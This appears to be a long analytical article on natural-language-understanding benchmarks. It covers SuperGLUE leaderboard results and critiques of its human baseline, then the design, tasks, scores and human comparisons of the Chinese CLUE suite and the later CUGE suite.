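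Adding synthetic examples to the human-labeled training data raised T5's SuperGLUE score from 89.3 to 90.4. About two thirds of the gain came from COPA and WSC, which have little training data. A smaller T5 trained on synthetic examples with no human labels scored 78.1, which was 6.3 points above GPT-3.

The leaderboard entry "T5 + Meena" (90.2) was almost certainly an earlier run of the same method. The model that generated the examples was a variant of Google's chatbot Meena, and the two entries have identical scores on four of the eight tasks.

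Microsoft's DeBERTa took a different route. BERT adds a word's position to its meaning in a single vector. DeBERTa keeps two vectors, one for content and one for relative position, and computes how much word i should attend to word j from three terms:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · k′ᵢⱼ + q′ⱼᵢ · kⱼ

Here q and k come from the content of the words, and q′ and k′ from the distance between them. The first term matches content with content, the second matches the content of word i with the position of word j, and the third matches the position of word i with the content of word j. Relative distance alone is not always enough. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both "store" and "mall" follow "new", but only "store" is the subject. DeBERTa therefore adds absolute positions just before it predicts the hidden words.

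Tests on a small model suggest that the design helped. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that this model scored 86.3 on MNLI, against 84.9 for RoBERTa retrained under the same conditions. For SuperGLUE, Microsoft also enlarged the model to 1.5 billion parameters, doubled the pre-training text to 160 GB and added a new fine-tuning method, which makes small changes to the word vectors and trains the model to give the same answer despite them. Microsoft did not test these changes separately on SuperGLUE, so it is unknown how much each contributed to the score.

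Google and Microsoft both claimed to be the first to pass the human baseline. The Google team dates its result to 20 December 2020, and the DeBERTa paper dates Microsoft's to 29 December. Microsoft (2021) announced on 6 January that a single DeBERTa model had scored 89.9, against 89.8 for humans. Before rounding, the lead was 0.09 points, which is how much one correct answer out of WSC's 146 adds to the overall score. An ensemble of DeBERTa models scored 90.3.

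The DeBERTa ensemble led by half a point on average, but it scored higher than people on only three tasks, BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, which all test reading comprehension. People scored higher on the other five. MultiRC alone added 1.1 points to DeBERTa's average relative to the human one, and without it people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, noted that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) calculated that people led by 88.7 to 87.6 when the scores were combined with a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one.

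Microsoft called the result a milestone towards general AI, but added that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration. Bowman, speaking for SuperGLUE's organisers, told VentureBeat that there was "no reason to believe that SuperGLUE will be able to detect further progress" beyond a small remaining margin. He said that its tasks had been among the hardest freely available two years earlier, and that the team had no successor planned for the near term.

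### From 90.3 to 91.3

Bowman was right about the margin. The top score rose by one point in the 21 months after DeBERTa's entry, although the teams tried very different things:

- ERNIE 3.0 learned from a database of facts as well as from ordinary text.
- ST-MoE is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only a small part of its parameters. It therefore costs about as much to run as an ordinary model of 32 billion parameters.
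- PaLM is a very large text generator of the same general type as GPT-3, and Google fine-tuned it for this entry.
- Vega v2 aimed to get more out of a fixed size. BERT hides words at random in pre-training, whereas Vega v2 picks out the words from which it has most to learn. For tasks with little data, it starts from prompts, here strings of learned vectors, that it has already tuned on related tasks.

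*Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), the report on Vega v2, reproduces the leaderboard of 8 October 2022, when Vega v2 took first place. Microsoft's Turing NLR v5 was third at 90.9, and the human baseline had dropped to eighth. The report lists "transductive fine-tuning" among the techniques without saying what data this involved. The term usually refers to training on unlabelled test inputs, which SuperGLUE forbids, so it is unclear from the report whether the entry followed the rules.

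PaLM has 360 times as many parameters as a single DeBERTa model but scored only half a point higher. This is an example of saturation, where top systems score so close together that a test no longer separates them. The ranking of these entries mostly reflects small differences on a few tasks.

The table compares people with DeBERTa and with the leaders of 2022. For CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD it gives only the F1 score.

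| Task | People | DeBERTa, ensemble | Vega v2 | Best of the top five, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| CB | 95.8 | 95.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | 81.8 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | 91.7 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.7 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

By October 2022 the lead over people no longer depended on MultiRC. Vega v2 was ahead on five tasks, and it led by an average of 0.7 points on these metrics across the seven tasks other than MultiRC. People still led on COPA, WSC and WiC, but only narrowly on the first two, where Vega v2 got three of COPA's 500 items and two of WSC's 146 wrong. On WiC the systems had barely improved, from T5's 76.9 in 2019 to 77.7 for the best of the top five three years later.

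### How the organisers measured people

The human baseline of 89.8 is the average of eight scores from five studies. Wang and colleagues took the scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers for the other four tasks. The workers practised on up to 30 development examples, checking each answer against the official one. Only those who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could go on to the test items.

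| Task | Who answered | Test items answered | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Five crowdworkers per item | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 |
| CB | Five crowdworkers per item | 100 of 250 | $23.75 |
| COPA | Five crowdworkers per item | 100 of 500 | $23.75 |
| WSC | Five crowdworkers per item | All 146 | $23.75 |
| RTE | Five crowdworkers per item | 500 of 3,000 | $17 |
| WiC | Annotators without training in lexicography | 300 of 1,400 | Undeclared |
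| MultiRC | Four native speakers | An earlier part of the test set | Undeclared |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowdworkers | All 10,000 | $3.60 |

Most of these details come from Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), who argue in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the comparison was unfair to people. They count MultiRC among the tasks that people answered in full. But Wang and colleagues note that the human score on MultiRC comes from a smaller, earlier instalment of the test set, so people and systems answered different sets of questions on the task that did most to put machines ahead.

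### Objections to "above human"

Declerck and colleagues object first to the small samples. On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions, 3% of the test set, and got 89% right. The margin of error is about six points, so the true human score could be anywhere from 83% to 95%, a range that includes the scores of all the top five systems of 2022. The small samples also weaken the results where people lead. On COPA, people got all 100 items right, but a group with a true accuracy of 97% would do that about one time in twenty, and several systems scored above 97%.

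They also point out that the studies turned people's answers into scores in different ways. Most took a majority vote, but the WiC study averaged the annotators' individual scores, which ran from 79 to 82. If five people were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time. That estimate is too high, because people tend to get the same confusing items wrong. People still lead on WiC, even though it is the one task where the human score is clearly lower than a majority vote would have given.

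The argument about pay is weaker. Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour may explain why people did so much worse than machines on ReCoRD, and that unreported pay may have contributed to the low human score on MultiRC. This is plausible, but they did not test whether higher pay raised scores.

The wrong labels are easier to check, since anyone can look at them. One BoolQ passage calls shower gel "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "yes". In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is officially true and "The object's mass" is officially false. Another asks how old an art collector was when he died. The article gives his age as 81, and the official labels are as follows:

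- "At the age of 81": true
- "81": false
- "80 years old": true
- "80": false

A careful reader must lose marks on such questions, especially on exact match. A system trained on thousands of questions labelled the same way can at least learn the annotators' regular habits. This may be part of why T5's developers were suspicious of the MultiRC metrics.

Not all of the examples are convincing. In CB, a speaker's statement "I don't think they should abolish it" is labelled as contradicting "they should abolish it". Declerck and colleagues would call the pair neutral, because not thinking something true does not make it untrue. But CB labels describe what the speaker is committed to, and in ordinary English "I don't think they should" means "I think they shouldn't". Declerck and colleagues make a better point about CB when they say the pattern is so regular that a system can learn it without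 understanding the conversation. They also picked their examples by hand and give no estimate of how many labels are wrong.

In a small experiment on WiC at a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants read six pairs of phrases and judged whether a word had the same sense in both. The majority disagreed with the official label on three of the six. Seventeen people thought that "fall" meant different things in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", while WiC labels the sense as the same. Six items, some of them chosen because they looked doubtful, do not show how common such cases are, but they may help explain why the systems stayed below 78. If dictionaries divide senses differently from readers, a system would have to follow the dictionary to get a perfect score.

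Some features of the human tests raised the human scores. The organisers dropped the weaker half of their crowdworkers before the test began. Majority voting corrected individual mistakes. CB includes only items on which the original annotators largely agreed, which removes many of the cases that people find hard. An average person working alone would probably have scored below 89.8 on several tasks, even with perfect labels.

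Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence for superhuman performance, but concede that it can't be ruled out without better experiments. That seems right for the systems they examined. The scores show that by 2022 several fine-tuned systems matched the official labels about as often as small, selected groups of crowdworkers did. The baseline is too rough to tell who was ahead when the difference is a point or two.

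### Vega v2's score of −0.4

Vega v2, the top entry in October 2022, scored −0.4 on the broad diagnostic set, which means that its answers had practically no relation to the correct ones. The other four systems in the top five scored between 67.8 and 72.9, and people scored 76.6.

If Vega v2's chance-level result on the diagnostic pairs was the model's real output, it would be a remarkable failure. SuperGLUE asks entrants to label these pairs with their RTE classifier, and Vega v2 had the highest RTE score of the five, 96.0. The diagnostic pairs are harder than those in RTE, but it is difficult to see how a classifier could lead on RTE and do no better than chance on the diagnostic pairs when models with slightly lower RTE scores did well on both.

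A placeholder file is a much likelier explanation. Vega v2 scored −0.4 on the diagnostic set and 100.0 for gender parity on Winogender, the other diagnostic set. The weakest baseline in the SuperGLUE paper, which averages word vectors, got exactly the same two scores. A system can get both by giving the same answer almost every time. The team may have submitted ready-made or nearly constant predictions for these two sets, which did not affect its rank. The Vega v2 report omits the diagnostic results, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

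Vega v2's score of −0.4 did not lower its place, but its 100.0 on Winogender became part of the debate about human performance. Declerck and colleagues count ten SuperGLUE tasks, including the two diagnostic sets, and write that machines outperform people on six of them. One of the six is Winogender, but only Vega v2 scored above the human parity score of 99.3. The next best system, ST-MoE, scored 96.1.

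## The design of CLUE for Chinese, 2019 to 2020

GLUE and SuperGLUE test only English. By 2019 Chinese researchers were adapting BERT and RoBERTa to their own language, but they had no shared suite for comparing the results. CLUE (Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation) provided nine tasks, a leaderboard and a large body of text for pre-training. The scores below date from 2020, and today's models are much stronger.

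### Why an English suite could not serve

Written Chinese has no spaces between words. Software for English can start from the spaces when splitting text into tokens, but software for Chinese must either treat each character as a token or work out where words begin and end. A technique that helps in English may therefore fail in Chinese, and *CLUE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a likely case.

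Chinese also has thousands of chengyu, fixed idioms that are usually four characters long. Readers often cannot work out their meaning from the characters alone. For example, "to mend the fence after the sheep are lost" means it is never too late to try.

Translating an English test into Chinese takes less work than writing a new one, but it can produce poor data. *OCNLI* (Hu, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) examined the Chinese part of XNLI, a set of NLI pairs in 15 languages. The Chinese training pairs are machine translations of MNLI, and the development pairs are human translations. When five native speakers relabelled the development pairs, their majority label matched the official one only 67% of the time. For pairs that Hu and colleagues collected directly in Chinese, the figure was at least 88%.

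Some translations are garbled, and others are correct but unlike anything a Chinese writer would produce. One describes the streets where Louisa May Alcott and Nathaniel Hawthorne lived, leaving the names in English and using the kind of long relative clauses that Chinese writers avoid. More than a tenth of the development examples contain over ten Roman letters.

Chinese models were also hard to compare because their makers had pre-trained them on different and fairly small collections of text. The Chinese Wikipedia holds about 1.1 GB, less than a tenth of what Google used for the English BERT. A gap in score between two Chinese models could come from their training text instead of their design, a problem RoBERTa had exposed on the GLUE leaderboard.

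### A volunteer project

CLUE began in October 2019 as ChineseGLUE. According to Synced's *‘ChineseGLUE’* (2019), its founders were researchers and enthusiasts, including graduates of Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities. They started with nine public data sets, among them the translated XNLI and a test of finding names in text. Only two of these, TNEWS and CMRC 2018, are in the final suite.

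The task list kept changing during 2020. A copy of the project's page from early that year, held by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists ten tasks, including CMNLI, another translation of MNLI, and a reading test in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, neither of which is in the final suite.

A task's scores could change even when its name did not. Between that page and the paper, the best baseline's score on the Winograd task rose from 74.6 to 81.4, and the smallest model's score on the reading task C3 fell from 50.3 to 31.9. A CLUE score from 2020 is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which version of the benchmark it comes from.

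Xu and colleagues, by then a group of 32, published the paper at a conference in December 2020. The CLUE benchmark organisation later built SuperCLUE for general-purpose models.

### The nine tasks

Xu and colleagues wanted varied, well-defined tasks that were hard but solvable and, ideally, tested something specific to Chinese. They also wanted tasks that resembled practical uses, which is why CLUE includes sorting apps into categories, a task with no equivalent in GLUE or SuperGLUE.

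| Task | What the system decides | Source of the text | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | Which of 15 categories does a headline belong to? | The news service Toutiao | 53,300 | 10,000 |
| IFLYTEK | Which of 119 categories does an app belong to? | App descriptions | 12,100 | 2,600 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | Does the pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 36 modern Chinese literary works | 1,244 | 290 |
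| AFQMC | Do two customer questions mean the same? | Customer service at Ant Financial | 34,300 | 3,900 |
| CSL | Are all the listed keywords real? | Abstracts in Chinese journals | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| OCNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | Five genres, from government reports to phone calls | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| CMRC 2018 | Which phrase in the passage answers the question? | Wikipedia | 10,000 | 4,900 |
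| ChID | Which idiom fills the gap? | News, novels, essays | 577,000 | 23,000 |
| C3 | Which of two to four options answers the question? | Chinese exams for language learners | 11,900 | 3,900 |

The metric is accuracy for every task except CMRC 2018, which uses exact match.

Several tasks have close English counterparts. CLUEWSC2020 copies the format of SuperGLUE's WSC, CMRC 2018 resembles SQuAD, and AFQMC resembles GLUE's Quora Question Pairs. But AFQMC, which makes up one ninth of the CLUE score, is much narrower than the Quora set. In the sample of training pairs that Hugging Face displays, almost every question concerns Ant's consumer credit products, such as why a credit option is missing from the payment app.

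### Filling in idioms

ChID is the task most specific to Chinese. Zheng, Huang and Sun (2019) built it by replacing the idioms in passages from news, novels and essays with blanks and offering a list of idioms for each blank. The hard part of the design is choosing the wrong options, because the task is too easy if they have nothing to do with the passage, and a question has two right answers if one of them is a true synonym of the correct idiom.

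Zheng and colleagues used word vectors to find a middle way. Annotators labelled pairs of idioms at different levels of vector similarity. Pairs with a similarity of 0.75 or more were often true synonyms, and most of those between 0.65 and 0.75 were near-synonyms, which have close meanings but cannot replace each other. So for each blank, Zheng and colleagues

1. dropped every idiom whose similarity to the answer was above 0.7,
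2. took the ten most similar idioms that remained and picked three of them at random,
3. added three more idioms at random from the rest of the vocabulary.

In one passage, everyone has become afraid to show up, and only one woman leans on her balcony to watch the soldiers pass. The correct idiom means being unwilling to meet people. The similar options mean disappearing from the scene, living alone away from the crowd, and knowing one's place. One of the random options means going smoothly.

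The choice of wrong options greatly affects the scores. Three university students averaged 87.1 on the standard test, 97.6 when all the wrong options were random and 82.2 when all were similar. The best model of 2019 scored 72.4, 82.0 and 66.2 on the same three versions.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model could build an idiom's meaning from its characters. When they replaced the vector for the whole idiom with the average of its four character vectors, the best model's score fell from 72.4 to 63.8.

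CLUE's version offers ten idioms to choose from instead of seven, and in the example on the project's early page, six passages share one list of ten. That page lists 84,709 training items, while the paper lists 577,000. The two figures are consistent if the first is the number of groups of passages and the second is the number of blanks. If no idiom is the answer twice within a group, a system can also rule out idioms it has already used.

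*Chengyu-Bench* (2025) calls ChID the standard test of idiom comprehension, but argues that filling in blanks cannot show whether a model recognises when an idiom is appropriate in a wider context.

### Real and fake keywords

In CSL, the system reads the abstract of a journal article with a few keywords and decides whether all of them are the article's own. To make a false example, Xu and colleagues replaced one real keyword with a fake. They found the fakes with tf-idf, a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of a document:

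tf-idf = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

A word scores high if it occurs often in this abstract and rarely in others. The fake keywords therefore fit the topic, and a system cannot spot them by looking for off-topic words. In one false example, the abstract is about tracing electronic data in audits and the keywords are "computer audit", "data trace" and "log file".

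"Log file" would be a reasonable keyword for such an article, so the correct answer depends partly on which keywords its authors chose. People scored only 84 on this task. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the technical vocabulary, but arbitrary labels probably contributed.

### Inference pairs written in Chinese

OCNLI replaced the translated inference data. Hu and colleagues collected about 56,000 sentence pairs using MNLI's method, in which a writer gets a sentence, called the premise, and writes a second one for each label. The writers were 145 students at leading Chinese universities, all native speakers majoring in Chinese or other languages. The premises came from government reports, news, two novels, a television talk show and telephone calls.

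Writers who need a contradiction tend to negate the sentence, which makes the task too easy. Hu and colleagues tried three changes:

- Writers produced three sentences per label instead of one, which forced them beyond the obvious choice.
- In some batches they could earn a bonus for varied sentences and for contradictions without a negating word.
- In others, only one contradiction in three could contain a negating word, and breaking the rule reduced the writer's pay.

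The changes made the pairs harder. A Chinese RoBERTa trained on translated data correctly labelled 78.9% of the pairs written under MNLI's instructions and 70.8% of those written under the strictest rule. Annotators agreed about as often in both cases. Five people labelled each pair in the development and test sets, which come from the batches with the bonus and the strict rule.

The rules did not remove shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair still scored about 65% on the test set, compared with 38% for always choosing the most common label. Where the rule limited negating words, "only" became a clue to contradiction instead.

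Hu and colleagues also compared the new data with translated data for training. RoBERTa scored 78.2 on the OCNLI test after fine-tuning on OCNLI's 50,000 pairs, and 70.4 after fine-tuning on XNLI's 392,000. This comparison favours OCNLI because the same group of students wrote its training and test pairs. On CLUE's diagnostic set, which other linguists wrote, the two versions scored 61.3 and 62.5, a difference within the variation between runs. The case against translation is therefore strong for test data, where a third of the labels may be wrong. OCNLI's advantage as training data is that it matched XNLI on the diagnostic set with an eighth of the examples.

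### Filtering out the easy items

Xu and colleagues filtered TNEWS and IFLYTEK to make them harder and to separate models more clearly. They used four-fold cross-validation with ALBERT-tiny, a BERT variant with 4 layers instead of 12 and about a twentieth of the parameters. They split each data set into four parts and tested the small model on each part after fine-tuning it on the other three. They then removed items that it had labelled correctly and divided the rest into training, development and test sets.

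Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model gets 600 of 1,000 headlines right and a large model gets 700, with 550 in common. If the filter removes the 600 that the small model got right, 400 remain. The large model gets 150 of them right, or 37.5%, and the small model gets none. The gap grows from 10 points to 37.5, and neither score is close to the model's accuracy on ordinary headlines. If 50 of the original headlines had wrong or doubtful labels and the small model missed them all, their share would rise from 5% to 12.5%.

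Xu and colleagues write that they removed only some of the easy headlines, so the real filter was milder. A freshly trained ALBERT-tiny still scored 53.4 on the remaining TNEWS headlines. Even this milder filter has effects in the same direction. A score of 59 on TNEWS does not mean that a model would misfile four in ten headlines on a news site, and the score is not comparable with results on unfiltered headlines. ALBERT-tiny is also one of CLUE's nine baselines, so the test contains items selected because that model had failed on them.

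The filter did little to separate models on TNEWS. All eight baselines except ALBERT-tiny scored between 56.2 and 59.5. The same seven models spread out more on IFLYTEK, from 57.9 to 63.0.

### A shared corpus and "certified" results

GLUE supplied no text for pre-training. CLUE supplies 214 GB of it, so that researchers can compare model designs on the same material.

| Part | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
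| News | 2.5 million articles from about 63,000 sources | 8 GB |
| Questions and answers | 4.1 million entries from community sites, only answers with at least three upvotes | 3 GB |
| Wikipedia | Chinese articles | 1.1 GB |
| Comments | Reviews from Dianping and Amazon | 2.3 GB |
| CLUECorpus2020 | Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 100 GB |
| CLUEOSCAR | A filtered selection from another Common Crawl collection | 100 GB |

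Xu and colleagues put the total at 76 billion "words", but these must be characters. For *CLUECorpusSmall*, PaddleNLP counts 5 billion characters in the first four parts, where the paper gives the same number of words. A Chinese character also normally takes up three bytes.

*CLUECorpus2020* (2020) reports that a model pre-trained on a small share of the 100 GB part did better than one pre-trained on Chinese Wikipedia. A model pre-trained on all of that part matched the best Chinese result at the time.

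CLUE does not require models to train on its corpus, and only three of its own nine baselines did, using just the 14 GB in the first four rows. The other six trained on Wikipedia, some with additional text, in amounts ranging from 0.4 billion tokens for BERT to 15 billion for Baidu's ERNIE. The best baseline was one of these six. CLUE made a controlled comparison possible, but its first results table does not contain one.

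The leaderboard also marks a score as "certified" if the model is open source and the organisers have reproduced the result. Entrants can still submit an undescribed system, like ALICE on GLUE, but readers can see that its score has not been checked. Certification confirms a score but does not explain why the model earned it.

### Nine models against people

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately for every task. They ran each one three times and reported the test score of the run that did best on the development set. Aggregate scores ranged from 56.0 for ALBERT-tiny to 74.9 for RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, a large Chinese version of RoBERTa. People scored 85.1, about 10 points above the best model.

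| Task | ALBERT-tiny | BERT | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | 53.4 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 |
| IFLYTEK | 48.7 | 60.3 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 3.0 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 | 98.0 | 16.6 |
| AFQMC | 69.9 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 81.0 | 4.4 |
| CSL | 74.6 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 84.0 | 1.9 |
| OCNLI | about 65 | 72.2 | 78.2 | 90.3 | 12.1 |
| CMRC 2018 | 53.7 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 92.4 | 15.8 |
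| ChID | 43.5 | 82.0 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| C3 | 31.9 | 64.5 | 72.3 | 96.0 | 23.7 |
| Aggregate score | 56.0 | 69.2 | 74.9 | 85.1 | 10.2 |

C3, CLUEWSC2020 and CMRC 2018 make up about three fifths of the total gap. The small model fell furthest behind BERT on the three reading tasks, by up to 38 points, and trailed by at most 12 points on the other tasks.

Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models, more pre-training text and whole-word masking all help. Whole-word masking is an adaptation to Chinese. BERT hides single characters, so it can often predict the hidden half of a two-character word from the visible half. Whole-word masking first divides the text into words, then hides all the characters of a word together. The baseline results do not isolate its effect, because the version of BERT that used it had also trained on 13 times as much text as the original. That version scored 0.9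 points higher on average over eight tasks.

### The tokeniser that did not transfer

The baseline XLNet-mid uses SentencePiece, a common tokeniser for English that learns from a corpus which strings of characters to treat as units. A unit can span several Chinese characters, and its boundaries may not match those of a word. In CMRC 2018, the model must mark where the answer begins and ends, which it cannot do exactly if the answer begins in the middle of a unit.

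XLNet-mid has twice as many layers as BERT and was trained on 13 times as much text, yet it scored 66.5 on CMRC 2018, against BERT's 69.7. On the project's early page, it trailed BERT by 4.7 points on exact match but only 2.0 on F1, which gives credit for partial overlap. Misplaced answer boundaries would produce this pattern. XLNet-mid beat BERT on the other two reading tasks, which only required choosing an option.

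Xu and colleagues take this as proof that Chinese needs its own suite. The tokeniser is probably not the whole explanation, because XLNet-mid was also 3.2 points behind BERT on AFQMC, which does not involve marking phrases. Training the same model with two tokenisers would isolate the tokeniser's effect.

### The Winograd scores

Seven of the nine baselines scored between 61.0 and 63.5 on CLUEWSC2020. This narrow range suggests that they had hardly learned the task, like the early GLUE entries, which all scored 65.1 on WNLI. ALBERT-tiny's apparent tie with BERT is therefore weak evidence about small models.

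Xu and colleagues compare the best Chinese score, 81.4, with the 89 that RoBERTa reached on the English version of the task in SuperGLUE. Most of this difference disappears when the methods are similar. The English entry treated the task as a choice between nouns. When Liu, Huang and colleagues tested RoBERTa with a yes-or-no method like that of the CLUE baselines, it scored only 80.

The Winograd task also has a large influence on the average. In *BURT*, Li and Zhao (2020) pre-trained a Chinese model by hiding whole phrases. It scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than BERT with whole-word masking on five CLUE tasks, and 13.4 points higher on the Winograd task. The Winograd gain is about 39 more correct answers out of 290, and it would add 1.5 points to the aggregate score. The other five gains together would add at most 0.3.

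### How people scored 85.1

Four of CLUE's human scores come from the papers that introduced OCNLI, CMRC 2018, ChID and C3. For the other five tasks, Xu and colleagues followed SuperGLUE's procedure. Three annotators practised on 30 to 50 development items, discussed their mistakes and then labelled 100 test items. Xu and colleagues took the majority label as the human answer.

The three-point human lead on IFLYTEK is not reliable, because the human score of 66 is based on 100 items and has a margin of error of about nine points. Individual annotators averaged 61.3, below the best model's 63.0, and humans were ahead only after voting. An earlier version of the paper reported a human score of 80, and the change to 66 lowers the human aggregate score by 1.6 points.

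The human score of 87.1 on ChID also can't be fairly compared with the models' scores, because the students Zheng and colleagues tested chose among seven idioms and CLUE's models choose among ten. People would probably score lower on CLUE's version.

TNEWS was among the hardest tasks for people, and the best model scored lowest on it. Xu and colleagues suggest that many headlines fit several categories, such as finance and technology, while the data set accepts only one. The filter may have made this worse, since a small model is likely to get headlines with two plausible categories wrong. Some of the missing 29 points therefore probably reflect the labels rather than a lack of understanding.

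### The diagnostic set

Chinese linguists wrote 514 sentence pairs for CLUE's diagnostic set, which covers nine phenomena. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the baselines on OCNLI and then tested them on these pairs. The metric is plain accuracy, so random guessing among the three labels scores about 33%.

| Phenomenon | Pairs | BERT | XLNet-mid | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
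| Time of event | 54 | 61.1 | 59.3 | 74.1 |
| Word meaning | 100 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 70.0 |
| Negation | 78 | 62.8 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Double negation | 24 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Argument structure (who does what) | 50 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Reference of pronouns and names | 48 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 58.3 |
| Common sense | 50 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparison | 50 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Monotonicity | 60 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
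| All | 514 | 53.5 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

Monotonicity concerns whether a statement about a group also holds for a smaller or larger group. For example, "Some students like to sing in the shower room" does not entail that some female students do. Monotonicity was the hardest category overall, as related patterns had been in GLUE's diagnostic set. The categories are small, so one answer changes the double negation score by 4.2 points.

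One pair shows a difficulty specific to the Chinese script. The two-character words for "sad" and "ugly" begin with the same character, so "Xiaohong is sad" and "Xiaohong is ugly" differ only in their last character. BERT and XLNet-mid predicted that the first sentence entails the second. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the overlap between the sentences, a shortcut already found in English NLI systems.

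## CLUE rankings and successors, 2020 to 2026

CLUE's best baseline scored 74.9 in 2020, about 10 points below the human score. The top entry reached 80.1 by December of that year, and systems from Tencent and Alibaba passed the human score in late 2022. The CLUE organisation now ranks models with a different test, SuperCLUE.

### Companies on the CLUE ranking

The figure of 80.1 comes from *Problems and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Evaluation*, a 2021 survey from Peking University by Dong, Sui and colleagues. They date CLUE from November 2020, which implies a gain of 5.2 points in a single month. But Xu and colleagues had posted the first version of the CLUE paper in April, so the rise was less sudden.

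In October 2021 the Chinese company Langboat and several universities released the Mengzi family of models. *Mengzi* (2021) reports new best results on CLUE from a lightweight model trained with no more computation than competing models.

A company could also come first on only part of CLUE. Tencent Tech's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Model Tops CLUE Leaderboard with Record Score* reports 80.888 points for Tencent's model Hunyuan. The headline doesn't mention that this record was on a separate leaderboard for the classification tasks.

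The first scores above the human one on the full suite were very close to it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent and Alibaba’s AI models understand Chinese better than humans*:

| Entry | CLUE score | Lead over people |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Hunyuan | 86.918 | 0.240 |
| Alibaba, AliceMind | 86.685 | 0.007 |
| People | 86.678 | |

The phone maker Oppo and the food delivery company Meituan came next. Alibaba's cloud division wrote that the result showed AI's understanding of Chinese had "reached a new level". (Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses.)

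CLUE's Winograd task has 290 test questions, and each correct answer adds 0.038 points to the aggregate score. Alibaba's lead is less than a fifth of that, and Tencent's equals about six such answers. The human aggregate is far less precise, because the margin of error on IFLYTEK, the app-sorting task, could alone shift it by about a point in either direction.

The human score on the website was 1.6 points higher than the 85.1 in the final CLUE paper. The organisers had lowered the human average by the same amount when they revised the IFLYTEK score, so the website probably still used the old average. If so, any earlier entry above 85.1 had already passed the corrected human score without anyone announcing it.

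When Tencent opened Hunyuan to businesses in September 2023, Quartz reported the company's claim that the model had a better command of Chinese than people do, and cited the same score of 86.918. By then the score was most of a year old, and it measured performance on nine fixed tasks, which is weak evidence about a chatbot for business customers.

### Criticism from Peking University

Dong and colleagues had described problems with such rankings before any system outscored people on CLUE. New tests had become so easy to build that there were dozens for natural language inference alone, and researchers could report results on whichever data set made their own model look best. On twelve well-known tests, the average gap between the best system and people had shrunk to less than three points.

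They also warn that a leaderboard's test set gradually becomes a "soft" development set, even when its labels are private. Their remedies include test sets that change at random between evaluations, and a rule that the best system should score below 90 out of 100 on a good test for at least two years.

LUGE is a collection of Chinese data sets that Baidu and the Chinese Information Processing Society launched in August 2020. Dong and colleagues found that two of its sentiment tests ranked the same pair of systems in opposite orders, although tests of the same ability should produce the same order. LUGE simply averaged the two scores.

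### CUGE

Dong and Sui then helped to build a suite along these lines, *CUGE* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2021). Its creators object to scoring models by one average over a flat list of data sets. Drawing on the syllabus of China's college entrance examination and the state of research, they divide language ability into seven parts: understanding words and sentences, understanding longer texts, finding information, writing, conversation, handling several languages, and mathematical reasoning. Each ability has one or more tasks, and each task has one or more of the suite's 21 data sets. Visitors to the website can build a leaderboard from only the abilities that interest them.

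The second change concerns the arithmetic. A good translation may score 25 on BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, while a mediocre classifier scores 80 on accuracy. In a plain average, the metrics with large numbers dominate. CUGE therefore divides each score by that of a fixed baseline model, Google's mT5-Small:

normalised score = 100 × (score of the model) / (score of mT5-Small)

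CUGE then averages the data set scores by task, the task scores by ability, and the ability scores into an overall index. Yao and colleagues tested four models on a short version with one data set per ability. On conversation, CPM-2, a Chinese model, scored 13.12 against the baseline's 8.76, or 150 when normalized. On mathematics it scored 69.4 against 18.4, or 377.

The published index does not follow this rule, however. Averaging the seven normalised scores gives different totals from the ones in the paper. The published totals are what comes out if one averages the raw scores first and then divides by the baseline's raw average:

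| Model | Parameters | Plain average of raw scores | Published index | Average of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-Small | 300 million | 32.5 | 100 | 100 |
| mT5-Large | 1.2 billion | 38.2 | 117 | 124 |
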